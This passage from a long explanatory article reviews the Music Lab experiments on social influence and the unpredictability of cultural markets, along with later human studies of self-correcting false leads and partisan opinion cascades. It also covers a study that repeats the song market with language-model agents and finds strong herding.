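U is above zero even when people choose independently, because any two groups of 700 people download somewhat different songs. To find out how much social influence adds, the researchers needed U for independent choosers in groups of the same size. They had only one independent world, but it had twice as many participants as an influence world. Since its participants did not react to one another, the researchers could split it at random into two halves and treat each half as a world. They averaged the results of 1,000 such splits, because any single split could be unusually even or uneven. Splitting an influence world would not have produced two separate influence worlds, because people in both halves had responded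 to the same download counts.

The song "This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky shows the size of this correction. *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008) lists its downloads in the eight influence worlds of experiment 1 as 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) gives the total downloads in each world. The song's share of downloads therefore ranged from 1.2 to 4.6 percent, with an average difference between worlds of 1.3 percentage points. In the independent world, 44 people downloaded the song. A typical random split of that world puts about 25 of them in one half and 19 in the other, and the average difference in share over many splits is about 0.7 points. Independent choice alone would therefore produce about half of the difference observed for this song.

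### Inequality and unpredictability both rose

The download counts affected which songs people played. In experiment 1, participants in the influence worlds had about a 20 percent chance of playing the most popular song at the time and about a 7 percent chance of playing one of average popularity (Salganik and Watts, 2009, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*). With the sorted list of experiment 2, the chances were almost 50 percent for the top song and about 5 percent for one in the middle. The counts had less effect on whether people downloaded a song after playing it. In experiment 1, participants downloaded 30.2 percent of the songs they played in the influence worlds and 29.3 percent in the independent world. The figures for experiment 2 were 40.1 and 38.8 percent. Influence apparently worked mainly by changing which songs people played,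 though these averages could hide differences between popular and unpopular songs.

The participant and download totals in the table come from the 2006 study, the Gini coefficients from Salganik and Watts, and the leading songs' shares from Ormerod and Glass.

| | Experiment 1, independent | Experiment 1, influence | Experiment 2, independent | Experiment 2, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
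| Participants | 1,441 | 5,708 (about 714 per world) | 1,446 | 5,746 (about 718 per world) |
| Downloads | 1,578 | 6,626 | 2,192 | 8,106 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Share of the most downloaded song | 4.9% | 5.4 to 9.7% | 3.6% | 12.8 to 19.3% |

In each experiment, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world. Every influence world in experiment 2 was also more unequal than every one in experiment 1. If the two sets of eight had come from the same distribution, the probability of complete separation in this direction would be 1 in 12,870.

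U was higher with social influence in both experiments. To test the difference, the researchers compared a randomly chosen pair of influence worlds with two groups made by randomly splitting the independent world. The two influence worlds were more similar to each other than the two groups were in less than 1 percent of comparisons in experiment 1 and less than 0.1 percent in experiment 2. In a 2008 talk, *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*, the researchers described the effects in experiment 1 as statistically significant but modest.

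U was about 50 percent higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1. The evidence for this increase is weaker than for the others (p ≈ 0.06) because it comes from comparing two sets of only eight worlds. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, but each world appears in seven of them, so the pairs provide much less information than 28 independent comparisons would.

The experiments also differed in ways other than the sorting. The share of women rose from 36 to 74 percent, probably because the researchers recruited from different parts of the same teen-interest website, and the songs appeared in a column instead of a grid. The new layout cannot explain the rise in inequality by itself, since inequality in the independent world fell from 0.24 to 0.19. The researchers did not expect the change in participants to matter much, but they had not assigned people to the two experiments at random.

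### What a song's appeal could predict

Songs with more intrinsic appeal did better on average. In general, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs were the least predictable in market share, because they could become either modest successes or huge hits. Songs in the middle varied most in rank, because they could move both up and down.

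One of these middle songs was "Lockdown" by the band 52metro. Watts reports in *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007) that it ranked 26th of 48 in the independent world, first in one influence world and 40th in another. Salganik gave the same two influence-world ranks in a radio interview (KWIT, 2014). The song is an extreme case. A handful of downloads can change ranks in the middle of the table, since the average song had about 17 downloads per world in experiment 1 and 21 in experiment 2. A few chance downloads are less likely to put a song in first place, because every winner in an influence world had at least 44.

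Watts also reports that a song in the top five by appeal had a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five of an influence world. A random draw would give each song about a 10 percent chance, so appeal mattered a lot, but half of the most appealing songs still finished outside the top five.

Salganik and Watts tested how well appeal predicts all the market shares in experiment 2 by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares over the 48 songs. Predicting the same share for every song gave a total error of 0.77, and using each song's share in the independent world gave 0.65, an improvement of 16 percent. Even with every song's appeal known, the prediction assigned about a third of all downloads to the wrong songs. This method understates the value of knowing the appeal, because hits were bigger in all the influence worlds than in the independent one, and a forecaster who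 allowed for that could have made better predictions from the same information.

Salganik and Watts point out that popularity counts give each person real and often useful information about what others like. But the more people act on the counts, the less the final counts reflect what people would have chosen on their own.

### How early the winners emerged

If early anchors determine much of the outcome, the eventual winner should often be ahead near the start. Ormerod and Glass examined each world when the mean number of downloads per song first exceeded the median by 10 percent, a sign that a few songs were becoming much more popular than the rest. In the influence worlds, this happened after 3 to 8 percent of the downloads. In four of the eight worlds with sorted lists, the song in sole first place at that point eventually won. These four songs had 7 to 13 downloads at that point and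 154 to 179 at the end. In the unsorted worlds of experiment 1, no song in sole first place at that point eventually won.

*Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (Colbaugh, Glass and Ormerod, 2009) uses nearly the same rule and reports nine correct predictions in ten sorted worlds, two of which came from a later experiment. Ormerod and Glass report only five correct predictions of a sole leader in the same ten worlds, so the higher figure deserves some caution. Colbaugh and colleagues also found that, among the top five songs in each sorted world, a song's share after the first 15 percent of the history explained about 80 percent of the variance in final share, while appeal explained less than half. Early share predicts final share partly because the final count includes the early downloads. The analysis also included only songs that had succeeded, which can distort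 the comparison with appeal.

Sorting seems to have determined whether early choices or appeal better predicted the songs' shares. In a recalculation of the human data, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports that in experiment 1, the first 30 participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.32 with later shares, while appeal had a correlation of 0.74 with the influence worlds' shares. In experiment 2, the correlations were 0.72 for early choices and 0.56 for appeal.

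A song may both lead early and win later because people like it, so an early lead does not prove that the lead caused the later success. Some striking early events also had little lasting effect. In one world of experiment 1, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, which sharply reduced inequality for a time, but that world ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.33, close to the median of the eight worlds.

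### What one market could not have shown

Social influence raised both G and U, and different songs won in different worlds among the eight. With only one influence world and one independent world, the researchers would have seen larger hits with social influence, but could not have told whether chance had selected them. Social influence might have simply enlarged the differences in appeal, so that the same songs won every time by a wider margin. G would then be high in every influence world, but U would stay near its baseline. The economist Sherwin Rosen had proposed an explanation of superstars along these lines, in which small differences in quality lead to large differences in success without any role for chance.

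Random assignment also rules out the most obvious alternative explanations for the variation. All worlds of an experiment ran during the same weeks and offered the same songs. When a popular blog mentioned experiment 1, the site assigned the burst of new visitors at random to all nine worlds. The groups still differed by chance, but the splits of the independent world show how much variation that produces. The excess over this baseline comes from participants' responses to the counts. The same configuration, with interchangeable participants, leads to different results because of what earlier participants happened to do, and this variation cannot be seen in a single history.

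The comparison measures the total effect of these accidents but doesn't identify which early choices caused it. Identifying them would require forcing the early choices, as in the urn example.

### The repetition with 2,930 participants

Most participants in the first two experiments were young Americans, who may be unusually easy to influence. Salganik and Watts therefore repeated experiment 2 in March and April 2005 with people from an unrelated study, and published the results in 2009. The 2,930 participants were split between one independent world and two influence worlds, and each influence world had about 735 people. In Salganik's data, 63 percent were 25 or older, compared with 10 percent in experiment 2. On average, they played twice as many songs as participants in experiment 2, but they downloaded only 17 percent of what they played, compared with 40 percent.

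Inequality in the two influence worlds was similar to that in experiment 2 and higher than in the new independent world, where G was 0.27. Unpredictability was again above its baseline, though apparently lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because participants played more songs and so were less likely to miss the appealing ones. But with only two influence worlds, U comes from a single comparison. The repetition is therefore better evidence that influence increases inequality than it is for any particular level of unpredictability.

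Which songs became popular depended partly on who took part. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds of experiment 2. With the older participants, it came fifth in one world and sixth in the other. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over all the influence worlds of an experiment. The correlation between these averages was 0.93 for experiments 1 and 2, which had similar participants, and 0.52 for experiments 2 and 3. With similar participants, averages over eight worlds were therefore highly repeatable, even though the results of individual worlds varied.

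The shares in a single world were of little use for predicting those in a different market. Using one influence world of the 2005 repetition to predict an influence world of experiment 2 reduced the error by only 2 percent compared with assuming equal shares. Predicting in the opposite direction increased the error by 3 percent. Knowing the independent choices of the right participants helped more, reducing the error in the repetition by 38 percent.

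### The researchers' own limits

Unlike a real market, Music Lab had no advertising, critics or radio stations, and participants could take part only once and could not share opinions on the site. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment. Music Lab's list of songs was also short and fixed, whereas real markets offer far more songs than anyone can play and keep adding new ones. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that a longer list would increase both inequality and unpredictability, and that songs of more similar appeal would reduce inequality but increase unpredictability.

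The researchers also concluded that more participants would probably not have changed the results much, because the curves of G and U were fairly flat by the time each influence world had about 700 participants. However, Colbaugh and colleagues modelled the song market with a linear urn function, under which worlds can look settled long before they converge. Later researchers have disputed whether the differences between the worlds would last.

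## Whether bad starts are corrected: later experiments with people

The original Music Lab experiments could not show what happens to a lead unrelated to a song's appeal. Salganik and Watts (2008) created such leads in *Leading the Herd Astray*, using a new version of the song market in which 12,207 people chose from 48 songs. After a start-up period with true download counts, the researchers inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped places and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. The site then added each new download to these false counts.

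For most songs, the false popularity became real as later participants acted on it. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not last. The inversion also weakened the correlation between appeal and popularity, and participants downloaded fewer songs in total.

Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed these data pair by pair. The inversion had put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs. The false lead shrank in all 20 pairs in both worlds. For most pairs, the better song received more downloads after the inversion than the worse one. The song that had fallen from first place to last beat its counterpart by 99 downloads to 58 among the second half of participants in one world, and by 75 to 74 in the other.

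Both readings can be right, since a promoted song may gain downloads from the promotion and still lose ground to the better song in its pair. But the experiment ended while the false leads were still shrinking, and 75 to 74 is practically a tie. Any claim about whether the worse songs would have lost all their false leads is an extrapolation.

### When copying is too weak to keep a false lead

Van de Rijt argues that popularity and appeal usually realign, and gives an exact condition for when they don't. Let A be the option with less intrinsic appeal. A can keep a majority only if, at some share above one half, the next person picks A with at least that probability. This means the urn function f must reach the diagonal somewhere to the right of one half.

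Suppose 15 percent of people would choose A on their own, but 95 percent of the early choosers pick it. If later choosers weigh their own preference and the displayed share equally, 55 percent of the next group choose A. Once that group is as large as the first, A's displayed share is 75 percent, and 45 percent of the following group choose it, so A loses its majority among new choosers even though they are still copying earlier ones.

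Van de Rijt took earlier experiments in which people saw what others had chosen, and compared the share of choices an option was shown to have with the share it then received. These experiments include a crowdfunding study by van de Rijt and colleagues, and Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, in which actors gave a wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant spoke.

| Promoted option | Displayed share | Share among those who chose next |
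|---|---|---|
| Wrong line, with all the actors agreeing | 100% | 37% |
| Wrong line, with one person giving the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Wrong guess about which urn a ball came from, large majority | 90% | 77% |
| The same guess, smaller majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petition with over a million signatures, against one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Crowdfunding project with four donations, against one with a single donation | 80% | 66% |
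| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| Wine with vinegar in it, against an untainted one | 88% | 17% |

The last column is lower than the middle one in every row, as self-correction requires. But the rows with displayed shares near 100 percent are weak evidence, because a few dissenters are enough to lower the figure. Under the majority-of-three rule with p = 0.9, a displayed share of 95 percent also leads to a lower share, 89 percent, but that system can still lock in at 85 percent. To rule out lock-in, an experimenter needs the response at every share between one half and one. The guesses at 64 percent and the donations at 80 percent are therefore better evidence on this point than Asch's lines.

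Van de Rijt split the downloads in each of the original Music Lab worlds into an earlier and a later half, then correlated the songs' ranks in each half with their ranks in the independent world. In experiment 1, the average correlation across the eight worlds rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.78 in the later half. Samples of the same size from the independent world gave 0.79 for the later half, so almost nothing remained to correct. In experiment 2, where the site sorted songs by downloads, the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for independent choosers. Seven of the eight worlds in experiment 2 moved towards the independent ranking. In the eighth, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.46, and a song with little success elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the other worlds.

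These are correlations of ranks, whereas U measures differences in share. The best song can come first in every world and still have twice the share in one world that it has in another. Van de Rijt does not dispute that U rose with social influence. He claims that popularity exaggerates differences in appeal but seldom reverses them permanently.

### Seven false leads run to the end

None of the earlier experiments lasted long enough to show where the shares would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one with 5,068 people from Amazon's online labour market. Each person answered seven two-option questions, such as which of two wallpapers or pieces of music they preferred, which of two film stars they would elect president, and which of two environmental measures was more promising. People in a pilot study had found these pairs hard to choose between. In the control group, which saw no counts,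 31 to 41 percent chose the less popular answer, A.

The main group saw a running count that started with a false lead for A, with 100 to 138 choices for A and 7 to 9 for B, which gave A about 93 percent. The first 100 participants chose A about half the time. The next 100 chose it somewhat less often, and later participants preferred B on all seven questions. Over the whole run of about 3,500 people, A received 34 to 43 percent of the choices, depending on the question. These shares differed from the control group's by at most 4.5 percentage points.

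These numbers give a rough estimate of how strongly people copied. While the first 100 participants chose, A's displayed share fell from 93 percent to about 74 percent and averaged about 82 percent. Its intrinsic appeal averaged 37 percent. The displayed share was thus about 45 points above A's appeal, and this added about 13 points to the choices for A, which corresponds to b = 0.3 in the linear urn function. With b = 0.3, a deviation halves whenever the total count grows 2.7-fold. The count grew about 30-fold, which is enough to shrink the false lead to about a tenth of its size.

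Van de Rijt expects correction to fail when something besides the popularity information keeps people on the leading option. They may never encounter the alternative, they may need to use what others use (as with technologies that have increasing returns), or others may punish them for deviating. Even where correction works, it can be slow enough for someone who manipulates the popularity counts to profit.

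A further group of about 550 people tested the first of these obstacles. The website drew two earlier choices at random for each participant. If one was A and the other B, the participant chose between them. If both were the same, the computer recorded that option automatically. Let x be A's share and q the probability that a participant with a real choice picks A. The urn function is then

f(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)q,

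and f(x) − x equals x(1 − x)(2q − 1). A's share grows whenever q is above one half, and it keeps growing until B has disappeared, because fewer and fewer people get to see B. If q is below one half, A disappears instead. Participants chose A 53.6 percent of the time on the election question and 55.1 percent on the environmental one, compared with 39.6 and 31.0 percent in the control group. Van de Rijt counts both as lock-in. The evidence for the election question is thin, since 53.6 percent is less than two standard errors above one half. On the other five questions q stayed between 35 and 43 percent.

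### How the site presents the options

Where a site puts an option also affects whether people encounter it. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) uses this to explain part of Music Lab's unpredictability. Even in the independent worlds, where songs appeared in random order, participants were more likely to play songs at the top of the column or on the left side of the grid.

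The model is a Pólya urn with an extra step. The chance that the next listener plays a song is proportional to the visibility of its position times the sum of its downloads and a fixed weight for the appeal of its title. The listener then downloads it with a probability that depends only on the song. The fixed weights of all 48 songs add up to α, which corresponds to the number of balls in the urn at the start. The best fit was α = 900 for the shuffled grid of experiment 1 and α = 200 for the sorted column of experiment 2. After about 1,000 downloads in a world, download counts would make up 53 percent of the total weight in experiment 1 and 83 percent in experiment 2.

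Krumme and colleagues report unpredictability (U) of 0.8 percentage points in the influence worlds of experiment 1 and 1.27 in those of experiment 2, compared with 0.5 and 0.4 for independent choosers. Social influence therefore added 0.3 points when the order was random and almost 0.9 when the list was sorted. If the different participants in the two experiments did not matter, about two thirds of the effect in experiment 2 came from the presentation and the other third from the counts alone.

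The model also suggests why correction takes time and may stay incomplete. In a simulation of experiment 2 with 100,000 plays instead of 2,500, downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 plays, because listeners increasingly found the songs they wanted to keep. An inverted list steers people away from those songs, which fits the lower number of downloads in *Leading the Herd astray*. Yet in this longer run U fell only from about 1.2 to 0.83 points and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.69, whereas without social influence U fell close to zero.

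Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, changed the ranking rule. Visitors to their site saw a list of ten science news stories, read one, and could recommend it. They divided the 1,621 participants among 16 worlds, with four worlds for each of four rules. Two rules ranked the stories by quality, defined as the proportion of a story's readers who recommended it. A popularity bar beside each story showed how many recommendations it had received.

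| Ranking rule | Popularity bars | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order | No | 19% | 0.35 |

When the site ranked stories by number of recommendations, a different story won in each of the four worlds. In two of them, the winner was the first story to be recommended. When the site ranked by quality and still showed the bars, two stories of similar quality shared the four wins. Unpredictability (U) was significantly lower than under the popularity ranking (p < 0.01) and not detectably different from that in the worlds without bars. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability comes from how a site uses social influence, not from social influence itself.

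The design supports a narrower conclusion. The site estimated quality from the readers of all 16 worlds together, so at any moment every world with a quality ranking showed its stories in the same order. These worlds were therefore not isolated from one another, and sharing an order would make them more alike even if that order were poor. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that a real site has only one history to learn from. Each world had only about 100 participants. The researchers calculated that they would need 16 worlds per rule to compare the quality ranking with the random order, and 50 to isolate the effect of the bars under a quality ranking.

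Still, the experiment identifies a workable remedy, which is to rank stories by the proportion of readers who recommend them instead of by the number of recommendations. The number rises when more people open a story, but neither a story's position nor the bars had a detectable effect on the proportion in this experiment. Ranking by proportion therefore weakens the feedback from early attention to later attention.

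### Parties that changed sides

This remedy is possible for songs and news stories because people can try them and judge for themselves. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) studied choices that give people much less to judge. They asked American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies or allowing robot lawyers. They had used pretests to find issues on which the parties did not already differ much. The researchers divided the 2,271 participants among ten worlds. In eight, each participant saw which party had so far been more likely to agree with the statement, but not by how much. In the other two, participants saw nothing about earlier answers.

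On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in some influence worlds and less likely in others. In one world, most Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. When Macy and colleagues compared the influence worlds in pairs, the majorities of both parties had switched sides in 20 percent of cases.

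Sampling noise alone can reverse small gaps between parties, so the size of the differences matters more than the number of switches. The gap in agreement between Democrats and Republicans differed by 28 percentage points, on average, between two influence worlds, whereas independent groups of this size would differ by about 7.5 points at most.

The first ten participants' answers predicted the later gap between the parties with a correlation of 0.67. The gap in the independent worlds was a weaker predictor. Macy and colleagues give its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The correct figure is probably 0.43, since 0.18 is about 0.43 squared.

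A repetition with 2,310 people produced weaker cascades. Before giving an opinion, these participants explained their party's position and then competed for 100 dollars by predicting which party would agree more. These tasks seem to have drawn attention to the content of the statements, and 38 percent of predictions went against the displayed trend. This time, the independent worlds predicted the outcome better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten participants did (0.42). The predictability of the same 20 issues therefore depended on how much weight people gave to earlier answers.

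Macy and colleagues looked for the correction that van de Rijt had described and found none between the first, middle and last thirds of participants, though they do not rule it out in a longer run. One reason is that their participants saw only which party led, so they felt the same pressure whether the lead was one point or forty, and a single dissenter did not weaken it. In van de Rijt's experiment, participants saw A's share, and every choice of B lowered that share and so weakened the pressure on the next person.

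The other reason is that songs and political positions can attract people differently. A listener who tries an unpopular song may like it and download it, and that download is evidence for the next listener. If a position attracts Democrats mainly because other Democrats hold it, examining it more closely gives them no reason to abandon it. In the two independent worlds, the parties did not differ significantly on any issue, so the positions' intrinsic appeal hardly favoured one party alignment over the other. Strong prior commitments presumably would, and Macy and colleagues do not extend their finding to issues such as abortion.

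### Strength of feedback and length of run

In *The marginal majority effect* (2026), Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, including van de Rijt, used urn functions to reconcile these results. They argue that if people respond to the mere fact that an option has a majority, the urn function jumps at one half, where the option moves from just behind to just ahead. Let M be the size of the jump, and let d be the probability of choosing B, the more appealing option, minus the probability of choosing A when the two are level. When A's share is just above one half, the next person chooses A with probability (1 − d + M)/2. This exceeds one half whenever M is larger than d, and A can then keep a majority permanently.

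If d = 0.1, M = 0.2 and the size of a lead makes no difference, the next person has a 45 percent chance of choosing A when the options are tied, 55 percent when A leads and 35 percent when A trails.

1. A lead of one for A has a probability of (0.55 − 0.45)/0.55, or 18 percent, of never disappearing. For B the figure is (0.65 − 0.35)/0.65, or 46 percent.
2. From a tie, A therefore takes a permanent lead with probability 0.45 × 0.18 = 0.08, and B with probability 0.55 × 0.46 = 0.25. Otherwise the options return to a tie and the process starts again.
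3. A wins in 0.08/(0.08 + 0.25), or about 24 percent, of runs. It then settles at 55 percent of the choices, whereas B settles at 65 percent when it wins.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues estimated M and d for the questions in three experiments. In van de Rijt's experiment, the jumps were at most 17 percentage points, and the control group's answers imply that d was at least 18, so lock-in was not expected, and none occurred. In the experiment by Macy and colleagues, the display itself created a jump, and d was generally small. The third experiment, by Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt, used 30 trivia questions with 30 to 45 worlds each. Lock-in occurred on some questions and never on others.

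Across all three, the less appealing option finished with a majority in 103 of 280 worlds where M exceeded d, and in 8 of 249 where it did not. This strongly supports the explanation, but the researchers estimated the jumps from the same worlds whose outcomes they explained, and they found only moderate support when they used separate data. A majority at the end of a run also might not last, particularly in the trivia experiment, where even the longer runs had only 100 participants.

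Whether a false lead is corrected depends on the length of the run as well as the strength of social influence. The table shows how the false lead in van de Rijt's experiment would develop on average under four urn functions. Option A starts with 93 percent of 120 choices and has an intrinsic appeal of 37 percent. In the last row, people choose A 57 percent of the time when it leads and 17 percent when it trails, so M = 0.4 and d = 0.26.

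| Urn function | A's share at 240 choices | At 3,600 | At 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, b = 0.3 | 71% | 42% | 37% |
| Linear, b = 0.6 | 79% | 51% | 41% |
| Linear, b = 0.9 | 89% | 77% | 65% |
| Jump at one half | 75% | 58% | 57% |

All four runs would look like lock-in after 240 choices, about the size of a world in the study by Macy and colleagues. After 3,600, roughly the length of van de Rijt's runs, A is much further ahead under the linear rule with b = 0.9 than under the jump, but only the jump keeps A ahead permanently. A run that stays wrong for a long time may therefore still be correcting itself slowly, while one that has corrected most of a false lead may never reverse it.

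The strength of feedback also depends on the task. In the trivia experiment, the jump was largest for geometry questions, smaller for art history and smallest for visual puzzles, which participants could solve by looking. It also tended to be small for matters of taste. People apparently follow a majority most readily when they doubt their own answer, so an urn function measured on one task may not hold for another. It may also not hold for another kind of participant. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* repeats the song market with language models in place of people.

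## The song market repeated with language models

Farnoosh Hashemi, Michael Macy, who also worked on the party experiment, and two colleagues repeated the Music Lab design with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, published in October 2026. They tested 13 models and ran 17 worlds for each, with 168,480 agents in all.

### One agent's turn

The songs had to be new because a model's training data might include existing songs and information about their popularity. Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 songs with the music program Suno and gave the agents only the titles, such as "Cactus in the Rain", and lyrics of about 150 words each. Each agent was a fresh call to the model with no memory of other calls. Its prompt began with a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite music genres. The personas gave agents running on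 the same model somewhat different tastes.

In a world with visible counts, a turn went as follows.

1. The agent saw all 48 titles, each with the number of recommendations it had received so far in that world. It had to pick exactly four, say numbers 1, 10, 12 and 20.
2. A second prompt showed the lyrics of those four songs, again with their counts. The agent answered yes or no to recommending each one, say yes to 1 and 20.
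3. The counts of songs 1 and 20 rose by one before the next agent's turn. The 44 songs that the agent had not picked could not gain anything from it.

The counts could therefore affect both which songs an agent read and what it thought of them.

For each model, the 1,440 agents in one independent world saw the titles in random order without counts. In eight *weak influence* worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts, but the order was random for each agent. In eight *strong influence* worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs were at the top of the list, and the prompt told agents so. Weak influence corresponds to experiment 1 of the Music Lab study and strong influence to experiment 2.

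The comparison with people is loose because no people did the new version of the task. The participants in 2006 heard the music, downloaded songs instead of recommending them, and chose how many to play. In experiment 1 they also saw a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. Comparisons among the 13 models are more reliable because they all did the same task with the same songs.

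### Distance from the independent baseline

The first measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between a world and the independent baseline. If a song's share is p in the world and q in the baseline, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all 48 songs. It is zero when the shares are identical. If there were only two songs, with equal shares in the baseline and an 80–20 split in the world, the divergence would be 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or 0.19. If all 48 songs had equal shares in the baseline and one took every recommendation in the world, it would be ln 48, or 3.9. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count because a song with recommendations in the world but none in the baseline would otherwise make the divergence infinite.

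KL divergence and unpredictability (U) measure different things. If eight worlds all end at 80 to 20 in favour of the same song, each has a divergence of 0.19 and U is zero. If four of them instead favour the other song by the same margin, the divergences are unchanged but U rises to 0.34.

All 13 models diverged from their baselines in both conditions. Under strong influence, the mean divergence was 1.62 for the eight non-reasoning models and about 0.5 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Exponentiated, these values mean that the typical recommendation went to a song with about five times its baseline share in the non-reasoning worlds and about 1.65 times in the reasoning worlds. For people, the factor was 1.3 or 1.4. GPT-5's divergence was close to that of people, while the divergence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was more than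 eight times as large as theirs.

Averaged over the 13 models, divergence was about four times the human value under strong influence and nine times under weak influence. The second ratio is probably too low, because the human value under weak influence works out to about 0.08, and people choosing independently in groups of that size would show about 0.04 by chance alone.

Sorting the list raised the models' mean divergence by 65 percent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only exception. If the two ratios are right, sorting must have raised divergence among people at least threefold. The numbers alone were therefore enough to influence the models, whereas people responded much more when popular songs were also listed first, as Krumme and colleagues had found for U.

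Part of the reason is that people tend to pick from the top of any list. In the independent worlds, most models chose about equally often from all 48 positions, and only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred the top. Hashemi and colleagues infer that the comparison under strong influence probably understates how much more the models respond to popularity itself than people do. They suggest testing this directly by listing the songs in increasing order of popularity. Without that test, it remains possible that visible counts make a model favour the top of a list that it would otherwise choose from evenly. A preference for the top cannot explain the results under weak influence, because each agent saw a different order.

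### Differences between worlds

U under strong influence averaged 2.9 percentage points for the non-reasoning models and about 1.5 for the reasoning models. People had 1.27 in experiment 2. These numbers look small because U is an average over 48 songs, most of which have tiny shares. Multiplying U by 24 gives the share of recommendations that would have to move to another song to make one world match another. (The factor is half of 48, because each moved recommendation changes two songs' shares.)

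| Population | Independent groups | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Eight non-reasoning models | 7% | 70% |
| Five reasoning models | 6% | 37% |
| People, experiment 2 | 10% | 30% |

When non-reasoning models were tested in isolation, two groups of 720 agents gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. Once agents saw the counts, two worlds with the same configuration disagreed about most of their recommendations. An evaluator who tested these models only in isolation would find highly repeatable preferences and miss this divergence.

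Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. Sorting the list increased U in every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

Influence also made the shares within each world more unequal. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.45 in the independent worlds to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. For people, the coefficient in the independent worlds was only 0.19, so the models' tastes were far more concentrated on a few songs even when they saw no counts.

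### Little sign of self-correction

To test for self-correction, the researchers used van de Rijt's method of comparing the earlier and later halves of each world. People's later choices were closer to the independent ranking than their earlier ones in 15 of 16 influence worlds. The models' choices moved either toward or away from that ranking, depending on the model and the world, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence.

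A change near zero could mean either lock-in or slow correction, because the record only doubles between the middle and the end of a world. Under a linear urn function with b = 0.5, a doubling shrinks an early deviation by 29 percent, which should be visible. With b = 0.9, it shrinks the deviation by 7 percent, which would be easy to miss among eight worlds. Hashemi and colleagues therefore say only that the models did not reliably correct themselves within 720 agents. A model that had stayed close to its baseline throughout would also show little change, because there was little to correct. A better test would start the models' worlds with a false lead, as some of the human experiments did.

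### How much the first 30 agents decided

The researchers also measured how well the choices of the first 30 agents in a world, 4 percent of the total, predicted those of the other 690. They correlated each song's share among the first 30 with its share among the rest, over all 384 combinations of 48 songs and eight worlds. For comparison, they correlated each song's share in the influence worlds with its intrinsic appeal.

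| Population | Strong influence, first 30 | Strong influence, appeal | Weak influence, first 30 | Weak influence, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.889 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.885 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.858 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.741 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.963 | 0.389 | 0.844 | 0.533 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.872 | 0.674 | 0.870 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.305 |
| Mean of five reasoning models | 0.882 | 0.689 | 0.878 | 0.738 |
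| Mean of eight non-reasoning models | 0.932 | 0.336 | 0.866 | 0.487 |
| People | 0.723 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.740 |

Under strong influence, a song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its later share better than its appeal did in all 13 models. Under weak influence, this held for every model except GPT-5. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds with sorted lists, later agents reproduced the early shares almost exactly, and those shares were only weakly related to what the model preferred in isolation. For GPT-5, early share and appeal both predicted later share well.

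Early choices and appeal overlap, so squaring these correlations doesn't give separate shares of the outcome due to each. For GPT-5 under strong influence, the squares are 79 percent for the first 30 agents and 66 percent for appeal, which add up to 145 percent. The first 30 agents have the same preferences as the rest, so a song that the model tends to choose usually does well both early and late, even without counts.

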